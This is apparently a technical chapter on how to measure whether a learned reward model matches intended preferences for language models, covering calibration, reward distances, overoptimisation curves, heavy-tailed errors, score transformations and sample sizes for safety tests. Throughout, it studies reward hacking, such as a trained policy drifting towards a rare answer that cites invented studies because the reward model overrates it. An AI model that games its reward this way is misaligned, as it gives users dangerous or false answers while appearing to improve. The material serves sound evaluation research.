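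Calibration error also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the scores makes every prediction more extreme, which changes the error, but it doesn't change the ratios between the gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with synthetic data in which they scrambled the signs and sizes of the gaps separately. A calibration measure responded to both kinds of scrambling and to a change of scale, so a poor value could have come from any of the three. Their own measure responded only when they scrambled the sizes.

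### Measures available for language models

For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, most of the machinery for sequential decisions is unnecessary. The only shaping left is a constant for each prompt, so a developer can subtract each prompt's average and compute a Pearson distance.

Treating each word as a step would make canonicalization relevant again. But because EPIC samples states independently, it would pair a text with an unrelated text as if one continued the other, and no reward model has learned to score such pairs. DARD and STARC avoid most or all of them, and the transitions they need are known exactly, since each new state is the old text plus one word.

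| Measure | What it needs | Use with language models today |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error, e | Intended utilities for every outcome, in one unit | A fixed list of responses; on a sample, only a lower limit |
| Pearson distance, prompt averages removed | Intended utilities for a sample of responses, in one unit | Yes, with a ground-truth reward or human magnitudes |
| Pearson Distance Correlation | Sizes of intended gaps for a sample of pairs | Yes, with the same data; needs accuracy alongside it |
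| EPIC | A true reward for each transition, and broad coverage | Agents that work in steps, mostly on benchmarks |
| DARD | The same, and a model of the environment | Agents in simulated environments |
| STARC | A true reward, samples from the environment and estimated returns for one policy | Agents in environments where the developer can run them |
| Calibration error | Labels or votes on which response is better | Yes, with ordinary comparison data |

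Only calibration works with the data that most developers already have. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends reward distances for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards, because they avoid the need to train a policy. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC this way to test how well models estimate an agent's progress towards a goal described in words. Because the true rewards depend only on the state, EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance. The benchmark reports the average distance over all trajectories. If it computes the correlation within each trajectory, a model could use a different unit for every task without increasing its distance.

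When no ground truth exists, a developer can build a stand-in, such as a reward model trained on a much larger set of human judgements. Pseudometrics obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from a learned objective to the truth is at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the truth. The second distance is unknown, but the developer needs to estimate it only once and can then compare any number of reward models with the stand-in with little extra effort.

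Noise in human magnitude judgements lowers every correlation with them. If two annotators' magnitudes correlate at 0.6 because each makes independent random errors, even a perfect objective would correlate with one annotator's judgements at only √0.6, or 0.77. Averaging five such annotators raises this limit to 0.94. The developer should also examine the responses with the largest remaining errors, because average agreement can stay high even when the objective misjudges a single dangerous response.

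## Testing the objective under optimisation

Distances and correlations measure how well a learned objective matches intended preferences on a fixed sample of outputs, but optimisation changes which outputs the system produces. A developer can check whether the match holds by optimising in small steps and comparing the learned scores with a ground-truth reward at each step.

### Running the test

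The ground-truth reward must play no part in the optimisation. People can supply it, but every step needs new labels, so researchers usually use a large reward model instead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons, then optimised against the smaller models. A developer can adapt their method as follows:

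1. Measure the starting policy's average learned score and average ground-truth reward on prompts kept out of training. Subtract these from all later averages, so that both curves start at zero.
2. Optimise a little. For best-of-N, this means raising N. For training, it means saving a copy of the policy at regular intervals.
3. Sample responses from the new policy and compute both averages, along with the KL divergence from the starting policy.
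4. Repeat the measures of ordering and magnitude on these new responses.
5. Carry on until well after the ground-truth reward has stopped rising.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64. The formula holds only if the language model never repeats a response. On the medical question, where the model often repeats responses, the formula gives 0.19 for best-of-2 instead of the true 0.12.

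A version of this test that skips training takes less compute. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, stored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and used them to compute the results of best-of-N. They also computed the results of ideal training with a KL penalty by weighting each stored response in proportion to e^(score/λ). However, a stored sample will usually miss very rare responses, which real training may eventually reach.

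Measuring again on the new responses shows whether further optimisation is likely to help. For the ideal policy at coefficient λ, differentiating the average intended utility with respect to 1/λ gives

rate of change of average utility = covariance of r and U under the current policy,

where r is the learned score and U the intended utility. A positive covariance means that slightly more optimisation raises the average utility, and a negative one means that it lowers it.

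Suppose the language model gives answer F to the medical question one time in a million. F says the combination is safe and cites invented studies. Its intended utility is −90, like that of the dangerous answer D, but the reward model overrates citations and scores it 12, above the complete answer A.

| KL coefficient λ | KL divergence | Average learned score | Average intended utility | Covariance |
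|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 5.5 | −0.7 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 21 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.71 | 10.03 | 8.5 | −2.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 10.2 | 0.1 | −18 |
| 0.1 | 13.8 | 12.0 | −90 | −0.08 |

The problem can't be detected from the learned score, which rises throughout, or from accuracy on the reference policy's answers, because only about 4 pairs in a million are in the wrong order. At λ = 0.25, F makes up 1.5% of answers, so a sample of 200 has a 95% chance of containing it at least once.

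Without F, the average intended utility could not fall along this path. The covariance is half the average product of the difference in score and the difference in utility between two independent draws. If the learned scores order every pair correctly, these differences never have opposite signs, so the covariance is never negative. A fall in ground-truth reward under ideal training therefore means that the learned scores order some pair of responses wrongly. In real training, the reward can also fall because one network answers all prompts and may get worse at some while improving at others.

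### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A correct ordering doesn't guarantee that the ground-truth reward will rise quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the speed depends on reward variance, the variance of the learned scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. If all the probable responses score about the same, the policy gradient is small and the policy hardly changes.

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

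(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to the ground-truth reward as well as to the learned one. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, because a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly once training begins.

Accuracy does not prevent slow optimisation, because a reward model can rank the probable responses correctly while giving them nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong but scores one good response far above the rest. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

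The medical question shows how a cardinal error can speed up training. Suppose the policy has stopped giving D and gives A 20% of the time and the terse answer B 80% of the time. On a scale from 0 for D to 1 for A, the gap between A and B is 0.01 under the intended utilities and 0.5 under the learned scores. With a separate parameter for each answer and no KL penalty, policy gradient shifts the odds towards A 50 times as fast with the learned scores. The gain is small because A is only 0.01 better than B under the intended utilities.

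Doubling all the scores quadruples their variance, so comparing variance between reward models makes sense only after normalisation. The theorem covers plain policy gradient and doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group and so cancels a uniformly small spread.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM, a reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts for which the compared responses came from Pythia. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping the order. After normalising all the scores to a common scale, they trained Pythia with each reward model for six passes through the prompts.

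| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

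The perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than models that ordered only about 66% of Pythia's pairs correctly but had a variance of about 0.63. In the first two passes or so, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the ground truth.

After one pass, the gain in ground-truth reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

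These correlations come from only six reward models. The Spearman correlation for variance was 0.71, and unrelated rankings of six items would reach that about 7% of the time. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses rise and fall together, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The artificial sixth model and the ground truth show that accuracy alone doesn't ensure fast training, but they provide little evidence about how much weight to give variance when choosing between ordinary reward models.

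The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training, the ground-truth reward under the learned models levelled off sooner and could decline. At a given level of ground-truth reward, accurate reward models typically kept the policy closer to its starting point.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but the ground-truth reward did not rise correspondingly because the reward model's accuracy was low. The best reward model differed between language models, so developers have to measure variance on the policy they will train.

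### Errors that help training

Low variance is a property of all the scores together. Shang, Strauss and colleagues, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead ask what a mistake about a single response does to training. In the simplest version of their model, the responses share no features, and each has a logit, a number that rises or falls as the response becomes more or less likely. During training,

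rate of change of a response's logit = its probability × (its score − the policy's average score).

A response therefore gains probability only if it scores above the average, and common responses gain it faster than rare ones, so a common, mediocre response can crowd out a rare, better one. When the best response starts out rare enough, training can stall near the mediocre one for an arbitrarily long time. This leads to three classes of error.

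| Error in the learned reward | Effect on training | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for a bad response | The policy concentrates on it | Harmful |
| A middling score for a bad response that is more common than the best one | The policy can stall near it | Harmful |
| A wrong score below the policy's starting average, for a response that isn't the best | Little, because the response loses probability anyway | Benign |
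| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never gives | Little, within a limited training time | Benign |
| A low score for a mediocre response that is more common than the best one | The policy moves straight to the best response | Beneficial |

The limit on training time matters for the fourth row because the longer training lasts, the rarer a response must be for the guarantee to hold. The required probability shrinks exponentially with training time. Answer F makes no difference at λ = 5, but at λ = 0.1 it makes up almost all of the policy's answers.

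In the medical example, undervaluing B is a beneficial error. The average intended utility under the reference policy is −0.7, so training on the intended utilities raises A at a rate of 0.2 × 10.7 = 2.1 and B at a rate of 0.7 × 9.7 = 6.8. This at first favours B over the better answer A. The average learned score is 5.5, just above B's score of 5, so training on the learned scores lowers B and raises only A. But the learned scores also understate how bad D is. With both objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, training on the learned scores lowers D at only about 60% of the speed of training on the intended utilities.

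### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use these classes to adjust ranking accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy counts an item as correct not only if the preferred response outscores every rejected one, but also if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. The condition is

highest score among rejected responses < max(score of preferred response, policy's average score).

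Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 10, D a score of 1 and B a score of 0. It wrongly ranks D above B, but the reference policy's average score is 2.1, so both are below average. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this error because training will move the policy towards A. Best-of-N could still return D instead of B, so the measure is suitable only for training. Its value also depends on both the policy and the reward model.

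The main test used each of 13 reward models to train four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with three runs per pairing, and ranked the reward models by the resulting gain in ground-truth reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted this ranking better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less ground-truth reward than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. A variant of harm-aware accuracy that gave more weight to probable responses did not consistently help.

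All the correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, unrelated rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.4 about 9% of the time, so no single result is convincing. The evidence for the adjustment is that it brought similar improvements with a second dataset, a different ground truth and a language model as judge. Shang and colleagues conclude that evaluating reward models reliably may require more than adjusting accuracy.

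They also tested the idea on rewards that a program can check. Each prompt set two constraints, and the researchers compared a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met with a reward of 1 for meeting both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the partial reward could lead the policy to learn only that one. The policy could learn both constraints faster with the all-or-nothing reward, even though a half-correct response then scored the same as a failure. In some cases, however, only the partial reward worked.

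### Overoptimisation curves

Harmful errors matter more the longer optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues called the result overoptimisation: the learned score keeps rising while the ground-truth reward first rises and then falls. Using GPT-3 models, they fitted the ground-truth gain R to the distance d from the starting policy, defined as the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-N: R = d · (α − β · d)

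reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, R returns to zero at e times the peak distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

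Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they were overoptimised less. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. If the learned score is the ground truth X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of learned score brings on average

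Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of ground truth. The noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, but beyond some length they no longer are.

### Newer evidence on the curves

Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M. Their theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, and gives an upper limit on the gain from any method with a KL budget of K:

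gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the information in the comparisons, limits the gain. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They tested this with a ground-truth model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A linear fit in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in log M did about equally well. If the gain were simply proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. The results cover best-of-N and reweighted samples, not trained policies or human preferences.

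Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

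A KL divergence that is safe for one system may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied training without a reference policy and found that the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia overoptimised severely at KL values where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions did not collapse immediately.

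*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes earlier work that found not only improvement followed by decline, but also steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The developer therefore has to measure the curve for the system in question.

### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail to limit the damage from errors in the learned reward if those errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Extreme errors are then rare, but a policy can make them likely enough to raise its average learned reward substantially while the KL penalty stays small.

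Suppose the starting policy's average score is zero. Choose a high threshold h and change the policy so that it scores above h with probability c/h. This raises the average score by about c or more, because the extra responses are worth more than h each. The cost is approximately

KL ≈ (c/h) · log( (c/h) / P(score > h) ).

With c = 1 and a heavy tail P(score > h) = h^(−3), the KL divergence is about 0.08 for h = 100 and 0.002 for h = 10,000, so the same gain requires almost no divergence when h is large. With the light tail P(score > h) = e^(−h), the divergence approaches 1 as h grows, so raising h no longer brings it close to zero.

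If the learned reward has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If the intended utility has a light tail, a policy that close cannot have a much higher average utility than the starting one. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

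The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the intended utility, and that utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Real errors are probably not independent of the intended utility. Real scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because a language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so the question is whether they behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

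The test sampled scores from two public reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller Pythia-based model's scores for random strings. The distribution of Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings was ambiguous, but real language models don't produce such text.

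Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is good evidence against an exploit that greatly raises that model's reward with little KL divergence, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

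Kwa and colleagues therefore need another explanation for the declines Gao and colleagues measured. They suggest that the errors depend on the utility, so that responses the reward model greatly overrates tend to be bad. Alternatively, the reward models in that earlier work may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

### Changing the tail without changing the order

A heavy tail can do harm even if the learned scores order every pair correctly. In the medical question without F, suppose the language model gives answer E once in a million times. E improves on A by explaining what to do if the user has already taken both medicines. Its intended utility is 11, but its learned score is 1,000. The learned scores still order all the answers correctly.

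Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust λ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. If the target is 0.15, the value that training reached with λ = 5, the best way to raise the average score is now to give E about 1.7% of the time and barely change anything else. The average learned score rises from 5.5 to 22, but the system still gives D 9.3% of the time, down from 10%.

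The developer can remove the tail by transforming the scores before training. Three common transformations are a ceiling, a sigmoid σ(r − r_ref) and a log-sigmoid log σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a reference response, here B. The KL divergence is 0.15 throughout the table.

| Transformation | Score of E | Ratio of the A–B gap to the B–D gap | Probability of D | Average intended utility |
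|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 9.3% | 0.02 |
| Ceiling at 10 | 10 (tied with A) | 1 to 1 | 2.9% | 6.6 |
| Sigmoid | 1.0 | 1 to 1 | 2.9% | 6.6 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.0 | 1 to 6.3 | 0.12% | 9.2 |

Every row except the ceiling has the same strict order, so pairwise accuracy and rank correlation are perfect for all of them, but the outcomes are very different. The log-sigmoid does best because it flattens only the high scores, which makes the drop from B to D larger than the drop from A to B, as it should be.

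That success depends on the choice of reference response. With the ordinary sigmoid, the ratio would be 1 to 74 if D were the reference, close to the intended 1 to 99, but 74 to 1 if A were. Squashing can also distort magnitudes that were already correct. With B as the reference, applying the sigmoid to the intended utilities would change their ratio from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 2. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would remove its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

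Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared transformations by training a language model with 2 billion parameters using PPO. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting version. The table shows how often the trained model won, after correcting for answer length.

| Transformation of the same reward model's scores | Order within a prompt | Win rate |
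|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | Unchanged | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | Ties at both ends | 0% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | Unchanged | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Unchanged | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid | Unchanged | 70.8% |

The same reward model, with the same pairwise accuracy, therefore produced either a nearly useless language model or a clearly improved one. The tail only partly explains this difference. At any moment, standardising the scores and rescaling them by their minimum and maximum differ only in unit and zero point, yet standardising gave a win rate of 0.03% and rescaling gave 67%. Rescaling divides the scores by their full range, which is larger than their standard deviation, so the rewards are smaller and a fixed KL penalty has more effect relative to them. In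 separate runs, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

Fu and colleagues attribute the sigmoid's benefit mainly to the stability of the critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict rewards and that learns poorly when rewards are very large. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. This fits their explanation, although GRPO's own normalisation would also reduce the sigmoid's effect.

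Clipping may have failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose as the scores rose. A fixed ceiling reduced the damage in other runs. But *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that capping the reward reduced exploitation but also erased the differences between good responses and the very best, which sometimes left the result worse than with the original scores. A sigmoid shrinks those differences without erasing them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) also found that transforming the reward reduced overoptimisation, particularly for responses with high scores.

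### Rare outputs in the wrong order

Answers E and F are equally rare but cause different problems. E should rank first, but its exaggerated score uses up the KL budget. The problem with F is that it is wrongly ranked above A, even though its score of 12 is unremarkable.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with no tail. Two outputs each have a probability of 49%, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4. The learned reward puts the two common outputs in the right order but ranks the third above both. It correctly orders 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting policy, but strong optimisation still concentrates on the worst output.

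An order-preserving transformation cannot correct such a mistake, but it can delay the damage. In the original scores, F's lead over A is 40% as large as A's lead over B. A sigmoid with B as the reference reduces this to about 1%. The policy then moves almost entirely to A long before it starts to favour F, which gives the developer more time to stop training. With extremely weak regularisation, the policy would still end up at F.

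Best-of-N helps separate ordinal from cardinal error because it uses only the order of the scores. If the ground-truth reward falls as N grows, the reward model must be ranking some responses wrongly, and no strictly increasing transformation of the scores will help. If best-of-N keeps raising the ground-truth reward but training at a similar KL divergence does not, the magnitudes of the scores are a likely cause, and the developer can repeat the training with transformed scores.

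The comparison is not conclusive, because training can reach responses that best-of-N rarely draws. Best-of-64, for example, has only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of including F. The developer should therefore also check the order of the trained policy's highest-scoring responses.

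## Deciding whether the match is good enough

No accuracy or correlation is high enough for every use, because the harm depends on which mistakes the learned objective makes and how serious they are. The developer should first decide how much regret is acceptable, such as an average loss of 0.1 units of intended utility per answer, and then check whether the evidence rules out anything worse.

Suppose a reward model compares two answers at a time to decide which one a user gets. Half the pairs are answers A and B, and the other half are B and a dangerous answer, D. Reward model X orders 95% of the pairs correctly and errs only between A and B. Reward model Y orders 99% correctly but errs only between B and D.

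| | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Errors per 1,000 comparisons | 50, costing 1 each | 10, costing 99 each |
| Expected loss per comparison | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Cost-weighted accuracy | 99.9% | 98.0% |

With a limit of 0.1, X passes and Y fails by a factor of ten. A rule requiring 97% accuracy would wrongly reject X and wrongly accept Y. A reward model that erred only between B and D would need an accuracy of about 99.95% to do as well as X.

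The last row of the table uses the formula

cost-weighted accuracy = total cost of the pairs ordered correctly / total cost of all pairs,

where the cost of a pair is the intended utility lost by picking the worse item. The result depends on the mix of pairs. If only a tenth of the pairs were B and D, and the reward models made the same number of errors, Y's cost-weighted accuracy would fall to 90.8% although its expected loss stayed at 0.99. The developer should therefore report the expected loss as well.

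Cost-weighted accuracy is suitable for selection, but it measures only whether each pair is in the right order. The learned scores in the running example get 100% on this measure, yet a system that uses them to choose between gambles can lose 49.

### Where the weights come from

The weights are intended gaps, so the developer can get them by offering annotators gambles or asking what they would pay. Medical researchers use a simpler method, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) explains with the example of prostate biopsies. If a man would have a biopsy when his risk of cancer is 20% or more, but not when it is lower, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at his threshold are 80 to 20. A threshold of 5% would imply a ratio of 19, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical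 utility of diagnostic tests* notes. A developer who would not attempt a full answer once the risk of D exceeded 1% is using a ratio of 99.

Vickers and colleagues repeat the calculation over a plausible range of thresholds instead of requiring an exact one, and compare the results with simple defaults. In data on 740 men, using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. Most men's thresholds probably lie between 10% and 40%, so the exact value hardly mattered.

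The choice between X and Y is just as robust. X is better whenever confusing B with D is more than five times as bad as confusing A with B, so an estimated ratio of 99 could be almost 20 times too high without changing the decision. The weights need to be more precise when two reward models have similar losses or when a loss is close to the limit.

Using language models to set the weights is risky. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which language models that rated the same responses hardly agreed on absolute scores, with agreement of 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had errors rated for severity from 0 to 4. Checks found that 33.5% of the language models' ratings of 2 were too high, compared with 13.7% of the human ones. If judges exaggerate moderate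 errors but not the worst ones, the weights understate how much worse the worst errors are.

Expert panels are more reliable but expensive. For *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible actions and counted an error as severe only if all three agreed. This rule reduces false alarms but may understate some real dangers. Weights from one application may be wrong for another. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) suggests fitting them to the decisions they are meant to support and checking them on new cases.

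### How many clean trials are enough

A costly error may be too rare to appear in an ordinary test. If errors have probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no errors in 300 trials, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. If each error causes a loss of 99, the expected loss could still be 0.99 per trial, as high as Y's. One error in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

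To keep the loss from one kind of error below a given limit, the developer needs about

n = 3 × cost of an error / tolerated loss

trials without such an error. With a tolerated loss of 0.1, that is 30 trials for an error that costs 1 and 2,970 for one that costs 99. An error that costs 10,000 would require 300,000.

Many safety tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a single failure. Kaur also derives a stricter standard. Suppose releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A test with no failures should then be at least 100 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of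 0.1% and "safe" means half that, the test needs 9,204 trials without a failure.

These figures assume that trials are independent and that someone would notice every error. Questions written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of trials per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 trials are worth only about 1,580. Noticing errors matters just as much. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers notice only 80% of dangerous answers, the limit for 3,000 trials rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

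Common small errors are a poor guide to the number of rare serious ones. Wang tried to use 21 language models' errors on easy questions to predict how often they would make severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate for only four models and too low for 17.

### Separate limits for separate stakes

Averaging over all questions can hide a high risk in a small group of them. Suppose only 1% of users' questions could lead to a dangerous answer like D. The average loss could then be below 0.1 per question even if the model gave dangerous answers to 10% of those questions, which few developers would accept.

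If the developer instead limits the loss to 0.1 for each question in that group, the error rate there must be below about 0.1%, and showing this requires 3,000 trials without an error. A random sample of all questions would need 300,000 to include that many from the high-stakes group, but the developer can collect 3,000 high-stakes questions directly and test the rest with a smaller sample. This approach depends on identifying the high-stakes questions correctly, because a dangerous question in the wrong group gets little testing.

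Results can also differ by the severity of the error. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave language models misleading input from a clinician. One version of GPT-5 repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful recommendations but 25.9% of those that could cause death. The potentially fatal errors may still do more harm overall, because each is so much worse. When the researchers counted only the steps that a model recommended consistently, 10 of 21 models repeated none of the potentially fatal recommendations. The true rate for those models could still be above zero, up to a limit that depends on how many such recommendations were tested.

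Each additional group makes it more likely that at least one will produce a falsely reassuring result by chance. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the groups. With five groups, each limit must hold with 99% confidence, so showing an error rate below 1% takes 459 error-free trials per group instead of 299.

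### Why the limit fails after optimisation

A clean test puts an upper limit on the error rate only for the inputs and outputs the developer sampled. Kaur points out that without an assumption connecting the test to actual use, the result puts no limit on harm in use. Optimisation weakens this connection by making some outputs much more common.

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as common as it is under the reference policy, because the selected response must be one of the N draws. If 3,000 answers from the reference policy include no dangerous one, the upper limit on the probability of a dangerous answer is 0.1% for a single answer and 0.4% for best-of-4.

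Training with a KL penalty can change much more. Under ideal training, a response's probability increases by a factor of at most

e^((its score − average score under the reference policy) / λ).

Answer F, which cites invented studies, scores 12, while the average score is 5.5. With λ = 5, the factor exp((12 − 5.5)/λ) is 3.7, so a test of the reference policy is still informative. With λ = 0.25, the factor is about 200 billion, and the test is useless. F's actual share of answers rises from one in a million to 1.5% at this λ, but a sample of 3,000 answers from the reference policy would almost certainly not include it.

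The developer therefore has to draw a new sample from the final policy. They should not use this sample to choose when to stop training, since picking the version that happens to pass would make the result look better than it is.

### Choosing among vetted answers

If a pharmacist approves A and B and removes D, the largest possible loss from a mistake is 1. Y then makes no errors, because its only error was between B and D. X's error between A and B remains, so Y is the better choice after vetting.

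With a tolerated loss of 0.1, the developer must show that the system picks the worse answer less than 10% of the time. If it picks the worse answer in 10 of 200 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 8%, which is low enough. The tests should use the same kinds of answer lists as the finished system. The only thing the developer needs to know about magnitudes is that no approved answer is much worse than the best.

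If even that is unknown, the pharmacist can apply a hard constraint by removing every answer they would not send. This takes the pharmacist's time, and the system can't help with questions for which nobody has prepared an answer. Vetting also has to be very accurate. If the system answered one question in 1,000 with a dangerous answer that the pharmacist had missed, the loss would be 0.099, nearly all that the developer will tolerate.

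### Training a chat model with a KL penalty

Four kinds of evidence are needed before training on the scores and releasing the result:

- the reward model orders the policy's own responses well, including the best ones and the serious mistakes
- human judgements of magnitude, in one unit for all prompts, roughly agree with the learned gaps
- the ground-truth reward keeps rising in stepwise optimisation tests up to the chosen stopping point
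- a new sample from the final policy keeps the loss within the limit for each high-stakes group

The second requirement matters because training trades improvements on some prompts against losses on others. The judgements can be rough as long as the decision stays the same over their plausible range.

The policy trained on the learned scores with λ = 5 fails the last requirement because it gives D 2.9% of the time. A sample of 100 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one D. Detecting that a policy is this dangerous takes far fewer answers than showing that one is safe.

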